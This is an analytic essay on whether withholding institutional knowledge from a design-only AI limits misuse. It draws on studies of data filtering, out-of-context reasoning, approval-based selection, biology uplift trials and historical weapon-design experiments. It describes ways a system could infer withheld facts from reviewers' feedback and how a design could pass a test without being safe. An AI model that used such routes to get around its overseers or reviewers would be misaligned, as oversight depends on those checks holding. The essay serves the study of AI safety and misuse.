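Experienced staff would help about as much as more designs. If they raised the chance of completing each step from 90% to 99%, a single design would have a 90% chance of being completed. That is slightly better than the chance of completing at least one of five designs with ordinary staff, and the company would pay for only one set of tests.

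Alternatives help much less if they share a weakness. If all five use the same solvent and there is a 50% chance that the examiner will accept it, the chance of completing at least one falls to about 46%, even if the other nine steps in each are as easy as before.

The same arithmetic applies to harmful designs, including the cell with the hidden leak. Someone who wants a dangerous object also benefits from alternatives, although suppliers and officials who recognise the purpose would make each step less likely to be completed.

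None of these percentages comes from real projects. Evidence from chip design, construction, chemistry and biology gives some idea of how often people can complete somebody else's design, and what it costs them.

### Chips and buildings

Chip design is probably engineering's closest match to the downward refinement property. Around 1980, Carver Mead and Lynn Conway taught designers to follow a short list of geometric rules, such as the minimum width of a wire and the minimum gap between wires. The MOSIS service then collected layouts from many designers and had factories manufacture them together. A designer who followed the rules did not need to know the factory's chemistry or negotiate with its managers.

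People who understood the factories wrote the rules, which are a sound abstraction in roughly the sense above. A factory can make any layout that follows them, but the circuit may still do nothing useful. A new battery chemistry has no such rules, and its first few projects would have to produce them.

Construction offers more data, because owners can choose whether to separate design from building. Under design-bid-build, a designer nearly finishes the drawings before the owner hires a general contractor, typically based on price. Under design-build, the owner hires one firm or team to design and build under a single contract, when the design is at most about 20% complete.

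Mark Konchar and Victor Sanvido compared these and a third arrangement in the 1990s, using 351 American building projects. *Project Delivery Systems* (1997), the Construction Industry Institute's summary of the research, put the median cost growth of design-build projects at about 2.4%, less than half the figure for design-bid-build. *Revisiting Project Delivery Performance* (Molenaar and Franz, 2018) repeated the analysis with 212 newer projects. The table shows each study's comparison of design-build with design-bid-build, adjusted for other differences between the projects.

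| Measure | Konchar and Sanvido | Molenaar and Franz |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per square foot | 6% lower | 0.3% lower |
| Growth in cost | 5.2 percentage points lower | 3.8 percentage points lower |
| Growth in schedule | 11.4 percentage points lower | 1.7 percentage points lower |
| Construction speed | 12% faster | 36% faster |
| Speed from start of design to completion | 33% faster | 102% faster |

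The advantage in speed looks large, but the evidence on cost is weak. In the newer study, the effect of design-build itself is statistically significant only for the two measures of speed. The models for cost growth and schedule growth explain only about a fifth of the variation between projects. Before adjustment, average cost growth was similar, at 2.8% for design-build and 3.2% for design-bid-build.

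Molenaar and Franz also list early hiring of the builder among the things that reduce cost growth. Their appendix doesn't support this well, because the effect is not statistically significant and, given how they describe the variable, its sign would associate early hiring with more cost growth.

Even the advantage in speed may have little to do with sharing knowledge. A design-build team can start digging before it has finished the drawings, which shortens the project even if the designers learn nothing from the builders. Owners may also have chosen design-build for projects that were likely to go quickly anyway. Molenaar and Franz adjust for size, building type and several other characteristics, but they cannot adjust for owners' unrecorded reasons for choosing design-build. *Moderating Effect of Project Type on the Relationship between Project Delivery Systems*, which covers 90 public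 buildings in Seoul, found that the comparison depended significantly on the type of project, with lower cost growth under design-build for non-residential buildings.

The interviews in the newer study are more informative about what people need from each other. Molenaar and Franz spoke to participants in nine of the best projects and seven of the worst. In 78% of the best and 29% of the worst, the designer and builder were working together before the detailed design was complete. The sample is small, and people may remember the teamwork on a successful project fondly.

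One of the best projects was a seven-storey apartment building under design-bid-build, so the designer and contractor had separate contracts. The owner still brought the team together before construction. The builders later found unexpected site conditions that could have pushed the cost far over budget, but the team worked around them and finished under budget. Separate contracts evidently don't stop people from completing a design if they talk to each other early.

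As evidence for the exclusion, the construction studies have two serious limits. First, architects know a great deal about building codes and suppliers, so even a designer who never meets the builder has considerable knowledge of institutions. Second, both studies cover only finished buildings, so they can show that separating designers from builders slows completion, but not how many designs people had to abandon.

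### Molecules from one laboratory's cupboard

Research in drug chemistry comes closer to testing what a designer loses by not knowing local facts. A program can propose a new molecule, but chemists have to make it from the chemicals they can get. In *Generate what you can make*, Hassen, Šícho and colleagues (2025) measured how much the set of available chemicals matters.

In one study, researchers used a program that works backwards from a molecule, splitting it into simpler ones until every piece is in a given stock of starting chemicals. They ran it with two stocks, 17.4 million commercially available chemicals and the 5,955 that a department at Leiden University had in-house. The program found a complete route for about 70% of the molecules in large test sets with the commercial stock, and for about 60% with the in-house stock, which was almost 3,000 times smaller.

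So people with limited local resources could still complete most of the designs, at least on paper, but the routes were two reactions longer on average. If each reaction had a 90% chance of working in practice, two more would cut the chance of success by about a fifth.

Hassen and colleagues then trained a program to design molecules that might block a human enzyme. When they rewarded it only for predicted activity, very few of its promising molecules had a route from either stock. When the reward also included a score that predicted whether a route existed, 20% to 30% of all its molecules were both promising and possible to make, according to the computer models.

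Hassen and colleagues trained one version of the score on routes from the in-house stock and another on routes from the commercial stock. The second version contained general information about which molecules chemists can make, but nothing about what the Leiden laboratory had in stock. When they checked the results against the in-house stock, they found that the two versions had produced similar numbers of molecules the laboratory could make, but the two sets had only 1,124 molecules in common.

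This gives fairly good support for withholding local knowledge, since a designer with sound general knowledge produced about as many workable designs as one with local knowledge. The local facts mostly changed which designs it found. A laboratory that withholds its stock list therefore loses little if any promising molecule will do, but it might miss the best molecule it can make.

The in-house score also shows a way to pass on local facts without listing them. The design program received only a number for each molecule, while the list of chemicals stayed with the route planner. Hassen and colleagues could rebuild the score within a day if the stock changed. A battery company could try a similar score for suppliers, but an examiner's judgement would be much harder to score.

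The laboratory test was small. After several rounds of filtering, experts chose three molecules with routes of only one or two reactions. The chemists made all three by the suggested routes, and one was active enough to be a useful starting point for a drug. Even if only half of such short routes worked, all three would succeed one time in eight. The experts also chose the molecules partly by what they call a "chemical eye", tacit knowledge that the program didn't have.

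### Building the genomes that a model proposed

Researchers' use of the Evo models to design bacteriophages is a larger test of the same arrangement, in which a model proposes and people build. According to Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026), the model produced thousands of candidate genomes, and the researchers narrowed them down with their own selection criteria, had the DNA made and tested the results against E. coli. The experiment appeared as a preprint in 2025 and later in *Science*, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*.

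According to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, the researchers selected 302 designs and managed to build 285 of them (94%). Sixteen of those (5.6%) produced working viruses. OpenAI's protein experiment with GPT-6, described earlier, also produced many more failures than successes.

People could therefore carry out nearly all of the instructions, and most of the failures came from weak biology in the designs. The models had no information about DNA suppliers, but there is no sign that this held anyone back. This fits the view that implementers can supply institutional knowledge that a plan lacks, at least in a well-equipped laboratory whose staff already know where to order DNA.

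But the researchers did much more than follow instructions. They chose a thoroughly studied virus as the starting point, adapted the models to its relatives and built the procedure for choosing among thousands of candidates. According to CAS, the models' raw output did not produce working genomes without these steps. The 5.6% success rate is for the models and an expert team together, and the models alone would have done worse.

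Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reports that the team also chose not to train the AI on any viral pathogens, out of concern that it might design viruses that could harm people. Unlike the exclusion, this restriction removes knowledge about dangerous objects themselves.

A low success rate was good enough because each attempt was fairly cheap and the researchers needed only a few successes. If every design independently has a 5.6% chance of working, a team needs about 12 designs for an even chance of at least one success and 52 for a 95% chance. But 46.2% of the designs closest to natural genomes worked, and at that rate five designs are enough for a 95% chance.

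The battery company could hardly afford to run full-scale fire tests on 52 new chemistries. It might manage to test five variants of a familiar lithium-ion cell, whose suppliers and approval tests its staff already know, but it would then give up much of what it wanted from a new chemistry.

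## Whether institutional knowledge stays out once people report back

When an examiner rejects a battery, the company has to tell the design-only system something about the rejection, or the next design may well fail for the same reason. Whatever the company passes on also teaches the system a little about the examiner. Over repeated failures, the people who make up for the system's ignorance of institutions can therefore remove that ignorance.

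Institutional knowledge can reach the system through the wording of the task, the reasons people give for rejecting a design, and their choice of which designs to approve. That choice conveys the knowledge even if nobody tells the system anything, because reviewers keep only the designs that suit them.

### What the task gives away

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even tasks that seem unrelated to people contain a little information about whoever set them. They call this information an implicit human model. An abstract puzzle can reveal something about its designer, particularly if it stands for a problem people care about.

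The specification for the grid battery reveals more than a puzzle would. It rules out cobalt, although no law of electrochemistry requires this, so a system that knows chemistry could conclude that somebody objects to the metal's price or source. Suppose the specification also requires three feet between groups of racks, but the system's simulation shows that two would stop a fire from spreading. The extra foot must come from somebody's rule or caution, and the use of feet hints at the country.

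One battery specification probably reveals too little to matter. The system can tell that somebody wants three feet, which the company needs it to know, but not who wants it or what would change their mind. A hundred specifications would reveal more, because the system could compare them and see which demands vary from place to place for no physical reason.

### How much a rejection can teach

A bare yes or no conveys at most one bit of information, so twenty verdicts can distinguish at most 2^20 = 1,048,576 possibilities. That would be enough to identify two suppliers, if each is one of a thousand.

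Real verdicts would usually convey less, because they reach the limit only if approval and refusal are equally likely each time and no verdict repeats what earlier ones revealed. If an examiner refuses nine designs in ten, each verdict conveys about 0.47 bits on average, and twenty of them can single out one possibility from only about 670.

Richer feedback raises the limit quickly. The table compares three kinds, with invented but plausible quantities.

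| What the company passes back | Most it can convey | Equivalent number of choices among 1,000 suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty yes-or-no verdicts | 20 bits | 2 |
| Ten physical limits, each set to one of 64 values | 60 bits | 6 |
| Twenty verdicts, each an approval or one of 31 standard reasons for refusal | 100 bits | 10 |

A letter in ordinary language can contain far more than any of these, including the examiner's name and the section of the code.

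The number of bits is an imperfect guide to the danger, though. The system has to be given almost all of an address or a permit number, because nothing else it knows would help it guess. It may need much less feedback to predict how people will behave. Suppose it reasons from general knowledge that a cautious official might object to a new cell for any of eight reasons. It could then learn which one applies from three well-chosen verdicts. Feedback therefore teaches the system most efficiently about how officials react, which is also the kind of institutional knowledge that developers have the strongest reason to exclude.

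### Experiments on knowledge left out of training

In the relevant experiments, researchers have removed biology, medicine, a language or everything written after a certain year, but never institutional knowledge. Their results therefore apply to excluding institutional knowledge only by analogy.

In *Deep Ignorance*, the most thorough of these experiments, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on data filtered to remove texts on topics related to biological weapons. The stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the initial training documents. The researchers tested the models for fairly harmless knowledge as a stand-in for the really dangerous material. When each possible answer was scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as chance, and the researchers found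 no loss of unrelated abilities. When they tried to teach the material back, the filtered models resisted relearning it through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words), more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

The results were very different when the prompt included the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the filtered and unfiltered models on them with and without the abstract. Both kinds of model did well when given the abstract.

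Like the abstract, a rejection letter gives the system information that was missing from its training, so a system that has never seen a fire code could still use the paragraph an examiner quotes. The test was easier than a redesign, because its questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, whereas changing a cell to meet an objection takes several steps of reasoning. But there is little reason to expect a gap in training to stop a capable system from understanding feedback.

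One extra safeguard, circuit breaking, did help. It trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a chosen topic. Filtered models with this training were less likely to answer correctly even when they had the abstract, but the safeguard failed when the researchers also retrained the models on the forbidden material. It would also defeat the battery company's purpose, because the system has to use a rejection to fix the design.

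O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. If they are right, permit rules should be fairly easy to leave out. The ability to predict how officials behave looks harder to leave out, because novels, news reports and emails are full of people being cautious, stubborn or flattered.

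The company also can't easily remove knowledge of permits from a general model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, notes that methods for removing knowledge after training may suppress a behaviour but leave the knowledge in place.

Later work has made filtering more precise. A filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard an entire paper on electrolytes, even if only one sentence mentions a regulator. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens to try to take out medicine and keep biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about a thirtieth. The effect grew with model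 size, and knowledge of biology declined only slightly.

Rathi and Radford also note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of leak in a small model trained on short stories in English and Spanish. The researchers tried to keep the model from learning Spanish, and found that filtering out Spanish stories became much less effective if even a few got through. Their own method steers what the model learns from known Spanish text into a small set of parameters, and much of what it learns from Spanish stories they overlooked ends up there too. They then set those parameters to zero. When they used the method to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, it slowed the model's learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

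These methods act during training, before any rejections arrive. They would help the battery company only if it retrained the system on records of its past projects, and then it would have to find every sentence about an examiner in thousands of engineering notes.

### Facts from after the cutoff

The closest example of institutional knowledge getting past an exclusion comes from models trained only on old texts. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) describes an exchange in which another AI asked Talkie who was president in 1936 and what legislation he had signed. Talkie named Roosevelt and three New Deal acts, with dates between 1933 and 1936. This is one conversation and not a test, but the developers had tried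 to leave out everything from those years, and laws are close to the kind of knowledge a design-only AI is meant to lack.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) explain how such facts can get in. Scans of old books carry library stamps, catalogue numbers and notes by later editors, and the training that teaches a model to follow instructions usually relies on answers written by modern people or modern AI. Luo and colleagues removed what they could, then checked their model against a list of 2,344 historical events. Models trained on old texts gave lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's probabilities changed much less with the date of the event. The cutoff largely worked, although Luo and colleagues still consider it difficult to eliminate every leak.

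Text is also easy to divide by date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of models with a separate version for each year, which researchers built so that a forecasting model could not have been trained on text about the events it was predicting. Nobody can divide text about batteries into engineering and institutions as cleanly. A fire-test report records physical measurements, but the choice of test reflects a regulator's concerns.

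Talkie also shows how examples in a prompt can make up for missing knowledge. Its developers gave it a few Python programs and the encoder for a simple cipher, then asked it to write the decoder. It succeeded by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, although its training text is older than the digital computer. *Talkie*, an online essay about the model, reports that it does much worse than modern models on such tasks but that performance improves with scale. A design-only system with a few old rejections in its prompt would also have examples to work from, and it would presumably be far more capable than Talkie.

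### Working out a rule from scattered hints

A model may be able to reconstruct a fact that nobody has stated. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both old models. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on statements of the distance between "City 50337" and various known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement identified the place. Afterwards the model could often identify it as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. In other experiments, models inferred the bias of a coin from individual flips and the definition of a function from its inputs and outputs.

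These abilities were unreliable, especially when a smaller model had to learn something complicated. The models also had a large advantage over a system under the exclusion, because they already knew where Paris was and only had to connect it to a new label. A system with no information about New York's fire department cannot recognise the department from its verdicts. It could still infer that whoever reviews these batteries refuses any solvent that burns below a certain temperature, because that rule is about solvents.

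Later experiments more closely resemble learning from approvals and refusals. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues trained models on choices between two options that followed a hidden pattern, such as always taking the riskier one. In some cases, the models could then describe themselves as risky, though their training contained only the choices. A record of approved and refused batteries is also a list of choices between two options, so training on it might similarly teach a system the examiner's preferences.

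A small amount of new data can also activate broader knowledge that a model already has. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that began to act as if it lived in the 19th century after researchers trained it to give bird names from that period. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to explain examples they see later. These results are a serious warning for a company that starts from a general language model and hopes that a narrow task will keep the model's knowledge of institutions dormant. They are less worrying for a model whose developers left that knowledge out from the start.

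Treutlein and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 without further training, putting up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt instead. It did worse on every task than the models they had trained. They did not let it reason step by step, as current models routinely do, so the gap may be smaller today. Still, the comparison somewhat supports never training the system on its own rejections.

### Selecting designs by approval

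Even if the system starts every attempt from the same saved state and nobody tells it why a design failed, the company can keep submitting designs until one passes. This is a form of the outer-loop optimisation that Kumar and Garrabrant describe. The choice of design then reflects knowledge of the reviewers that no part of the system contains.

Let a review catch a certain flawed design 80% of the time, and let each verdict be independent of the others. The chance that the design passes at least once in n submissions is:

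P(pass) = 1 − 0.8^n

This is 20% for one submission and 67% for five in total. The company can get this result by resubmitting, without a model of the reviewer.

Approval also becomes weaker evidence that a design is sound when the company can resubmit designs. If half of all designs are sound, and each review passes 90% of sound designs and 20% of flawed ones, a design that passes on a single attempt has an 82% chance of being sound. If the company may submit every design up to five times, nearly all the sound ones eventually pass, but so do two-thirds of the flawed ones, and the chance that an approved design is sound falls to 60%.

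Real reviews could do much better than this, because verdicts on the same design are rarely independent. A cell that catches fire in one test will probably catch fire in the next. If the review catches the same 80% of flawed designs every time, submitting them again makes no difference. An examiner who keeps a file on each product might also look harder at one that has already failed.

Reviews could also do worse, because companies usually change a design before they resubmit it. If the change removes the visible sign of a flaw but not the flaw, the next reviewer is less likely to catch it. Suppose the chance of catching it is 80% on the first attempt, 60% on the second and 40% on the third. The design then has an 81% chance of passing within three attempts. An examiner who asked for a specific correction may check only that correction, and a company that can't get approval in one city can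 apply in another.

Selection also changes which flaws remain. Suppose 100 designs burn too fiercely and another 100 slowly leak toxic gas. If one review catches 80% of the first group and none of the second, 120 flawed designs remain, and five out of six leak. This can happen even if nobody intends to favour leaks and the system has no information about the review.

A system that modelled its reviewers could examine thousands of versions by itself and submit only one it expected to pass. The battery company might make only five attempts, because it has to pay for each one.

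Drexler's engineering scheme includes a catalogue of past designs, which he compares to a growing set of provisional if-then rules. Later projects can start from this catalogue, so the effects of selection could build up from one project to the next. If the company counts approval as part of performance, the catalogue gradually becomes a record of what examiners accept. The company could admit designs based on physical measurements alone, but then some new projects would start from designs that no city will approve.

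A better protection is to reserve one test and never use its results to revise a design. For example, a laboratory could run a long test for gas on the final candidate, and the company would abandon a cell that failed instead of adjusting it until it passed. The drawback is that the company would abandon some cells that a small change would have fixed.

### What restarting prevents

Starting every project from the same saved state keeps the system from combining the lessons of many projects. It also rules out the kind of learning that Treutlein's and Betley's experiments produced, since the system's parameters never change.

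Filtering the training data doesn't remove information from the prompt. To repair a rejected battery, the system needs the old design and some account of what was wrong, and the models in *Deep Ignorance* could immediately use information supplied in the prompt. The company could instead restart the system after every rejection and give it only a corrected specification, but the system might then return a completely different cell, and the company would have to repeat all the tests that the old one had passed.

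A system without memory would also need many more rounds in longer programmes. Suppose it takes four rounds to find a design that one city's examiner will accept, and a system with memory needs only one round for each later project there. Ten projects would take 13 rounds with memory and 40 without it. Some of those rounds would include full-scale fire tests, so few companies would accept the difference. They would write what they had learned into the next specification, and the system would receive the information again as part of its task.

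That is still an improvement in one respect, because people can read a specification and cross out a line, which they cannot do with a neural network's parameters.

### What physical limits hide

Passing back only physical quantities keeps out names, procedures and tone. This works well for settled rules such as the spacing between racks, where the main drawback is that the system can't tell which limits are negotiable. If it receives one of New York's required distances as a fixed number, it has no reason to look for a cell whose test results would allow a shorter distance.

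The company could pass on the rule as a formula with only physical terms, where less heat released in the test means a shorter required distance. The system would then find better layouts, but it would also have a reason to design for the test. If the test imitates a real fire poorly, the system can exploit the difference without any information about the fire department. A limit in physical units can therefore still reflect the review more than the hazard.

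### What people lose in translation

Somebody has to turn each rejection into such a limit. If an examiner writes that a solvent is not safe enough, an engineer might guess that the problem is how easily it ignites, how toxic its smoke is or how little anyone knows about it. If all three explanations are equally likely and the engineer can only test them one at a time, finding the right one takes two rounds on average, though phoning the examiner may be faster.

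The examiner's unfamiliarity with a solvent can't be restated as a physical requirement. The engineer can bar the solvent, which may rule out the best cell, or leave it in and try to persuade the examiner with more data. A cautious engineer might bar a whole family of solvents. All of this takes expert time, most of all for new chemistries, where the company had the most to gain from the system.

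Luo and colleagues had a similar problem when they taught their 1913 model to follow instructions without letting modern ideas in. They used a program to discard any answer containing a word that was in neither an old source text nor a short list of common function words. They thought it wasn't enough to ask a modern model to imitate old prose, because its wording would still carry modern influence. The battery company could likewise reject any message to the system that uses words or units outside an approved list. That would also make it safer to give the translation to a general language model, which would be much cheaper than an engineer.

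But a list of permitted words cannot control why the translator picks one limit over another. The translator wants the battery approved, so an engineer who has noticed that reviewers react badly to smoke might ask for a cell that smokes less, even though the real hazard is the heat. The system would then design for that request.

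## How far the implementers' own knowledge decides whether harm occurs

An engineer who asks for a cell that gives off less smoke is supplying knowledge the design system lacks. People who build dangerous things can do the same. Leaving institutional knowledge out of the system therefore makes a dangerous project less likely to succeed only if the people involved lack that knowledge too.

Suppose a project needs a design that works, the technical skill to build it, and institutional knowledge, which either the system or the implementers can supply. Let d be the chance that the design works and s the chance that the implementers have the skill. Let a be the chance that the system has the institutional knowledge, and h the chance that the implementers have it. If these are all independent:

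P(success) = d × s × [1 − (1 − a)(1 − h)]

The exclusion sets a to zero, which reduces the part in square brackets to h. If a would otherwise be 50%, the exclusion lowers the bracketed part only from 97.5% to 95% for a company whose h is 95%, but from 55% to 10% for a skilled person working alone whose h is 10%. If s is close to zero, the project will probably fail regardless of what anyone knows about suppliers.

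Based on these invented numbers, the exclusion seems to matter most for people who have technical skill but know little about institutions. Researchers have mostly studied people outside this group.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can make up for missing laboratory skill. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience and randomly split them into two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that model a virology procedure.

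Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have helped modestly or even hindered slightly, but they probably didn't triple anyone's chances. People with language models also tended to get further before they stopped, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people with the models than without them completed the step.

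The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at the success rates it found. Its planners had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group would complete the core sequence. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

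We would learn little about withholding institutional knowledge even from a much larger version of the trial, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. Participants had to work out which materials they needed, but they didn't have to buy any, find premises or persuade a supplier to deal with them. Hong and colleagues list this among the trial's limitations and warn against concluding that the participants could have set up a laboratory of their own.

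The trial also compared people who had language models with people without them. Like other general-purpose models, these presumably contained a fair amount of information about suppliers and regulators. Removing that information would probably not have changed the results, but only because the researchers had already done the work that required it.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the low success rates is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is hard to convey in a text chat. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation because a video can show how to hold an instrument.

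Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) put more of the blame on the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis of the transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. In that task, people had to choose materials on a computer before doing any work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle.

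But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used a wrong one. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, only 29 people went into the laboratory with a workable plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Nobody can tell whether the others would have managed the practical work with a better plan. Still, some of what looked like a low s in the formula was really a low d.

This matters for predictions because designs can improve much faster than people's practical skills. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and they think a new trial could show a larger benefit. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. In a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, a researcher from the original trial proposes running such trials about twice a year. The first one cost $1.9 million,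 but the researcher says a shortage of experienced staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compares novices on tasks that can be done entirely on a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The benefit seems to be much greater when the tasks involve no practical work. Even then, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the people were sometimes the weak point.

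Experiments also require decisions that the models are not yet good at. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 points in real drug and genomics projects and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about two in five of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory actually decided. This is a company's own benchmark, and a laboratory's decision is not always the best one. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. Unlike most novices, an experienced scientist could supply such hints.

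That suggests experts would gain more from the same model than novices do. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), also suggests that the benefit may depend on what users already know. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this in the one task where they could check, but all their participants were beginners, so they could compare only a narrow range of experience. The METR post says trials with teams of experts will be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

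Lack of skill is also only one of the obstacles to causing a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These are only opinions, but they suggest that the forecasters expect other obstacles to remain.

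### A weapon design on paper

In 1964, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an American weapons lab, began the Nth Country Experiment to test whether capable people could design a nuclear weapon using only published sources and without dealing with suppliers. It gave the task to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, one of whom was later replaced by a third. After about three person-years of work, they had a complete design on paper, and a veteran weapons designer told them it would have worked (National Security Archive, 2025).

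The physicists were in much the same position as a design-only system under the exclusion. Their implementer was an imaginary small country, whose treasury decided which nuclear material it could afford, much as the battery company could give its system a price without naming a supplier. The physicists and their supervisors could communicate only in writing, so that nobody would give away a secret by looking surprised. The laboratory evidently took seriously the risk that feedback would reveal what it was withholding.

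The experiment is good evidence that designers can produce something dangerous without knowing how anyone would get it built, but it is no evidence that the imaginary country could have built it. The design report assumed that the country already had specialised factories and workshops, and it estimated that making the nuclear material would take several hundred employees. The veteran designer also suggested that not just any three physicists could have done the same work, and said that these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

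MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, give reasons to doubt that a written design is much help on its own. They draw on the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to nuclear weapons. They think that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would become "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense, because later engineers would partly have to reinvent them even with the documents.

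An article in The Independent gives the Manhattan Project as an example. The project's physicists expected producing the nuclear material to be the difficult part. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner advised him against joining Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

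The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the Livermore physicists showed that a few clever people can get the physics right on paper, while MacKenzie and Spinardi are mostly concerned with what it takes to build a working device from such a design. A design-only system would make the design work quicker, but building the device would still depend on the implementers.

Researchers disagree about how long implementers' lack of knowledge will remain a serious obstacle to causing harm. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs disputes the claim that step-by-step instructions from an AI remove this obstacle, partly because people always have to adapt a written procedure to local conditions. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has already reduced the obstacle.

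Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists money, sites and organisations able to manage a large construction project among the prerequisites for a weapons programme. The implementer has to supply all of these. Excluding knowledge of institutions from the AI would therefore have little effect, because a government that has the prerequisites does not need an AI's advice on procurement, and one that lacks them needs far more than advice.

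### Molecules that nobody made and a fusor that somebody did

According to Tech Brew (2022), a conference asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for medicines, to talk about how others might misuse its technology. Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi (2022) report in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that when the company tested such misuse with its own molecule-designing model, the model took less than six hours to propose a large number of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. In *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022) put the number in the thousands.

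Nobody made the molecules, so their toxicity is only predicted. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) calls the work a "computational proof", which is accurate only if it means proof of what the model can generate.

The exclusion would probably have made no difference here, as with the protein models described earlier. The company already had institutional knowledge, since finding suppliers and dealing with regulators is part of developing any drug. The people who had the designs didn't make the molecules because they didn't want to.

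Hudhayfa Nazoordeen, a mathematics student in San Francisco with little hardware experience, built a fusor in his bedroom in 2024, according to Core Memory's *A Young Man Used AI to Build A Nuclear Fusor*. A fusor can fuse atoms but uses more energy than it produces, so it falls far short of the garage generator in Wentworth's scenario. Nazoordeen bought the parts by mail order and relied on guidance from Claude and other AI tools. He later ran a 36-hour livestream to offer evidence that the machine had achieved fusion.

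Nazoordeen, a near-novice, completed a difficult physical project with an AI, but we can't tell from his story how much the AI contributed, so it isn't a clear counterexample to the laboratory trial. He contacted dozens of people who had tried to build fusors, and they gave him advice and warnings. The trial had blocked email and messaging to prevent this kind of help. His story is also a single case, and people rarely write articles about failed attempts to build a fusor.

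Institutional knowledge mattered little here. Anyone can order parts online, and the article mentions no permit or inspection. An AI that knew nothing about vendors could have given much the same advice about the machine.

### Where the studies fall

The table sorts these studies by whether the system has institutional knowledge and whether its implementers are capable, meaning that they have both the technical skill and the knowledge of institutions to carry out the work. It also includes the bacteriophage genomes described earlier and a harmless project by Ginkgo Bioworks and OpenAI. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes how people chose that project's goal and set the limits, GPT-5 designed the experiments, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran more than 36,000 of them. The project cut the cost of making a protein by 40%, though the team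 also improved its ingredients during the work.

| | System without institutional knowledge | System with institutional knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Capable implementers | Bacteriophage genomes: working viruses. Urbina and colleagues: toxic candidates, which nobody made. Nth Country Experiment, with physicists in the system's place and an imaginary country as implementer: a credible design, which nobody built | Ginkgo and GPT-5: cheaper protein |
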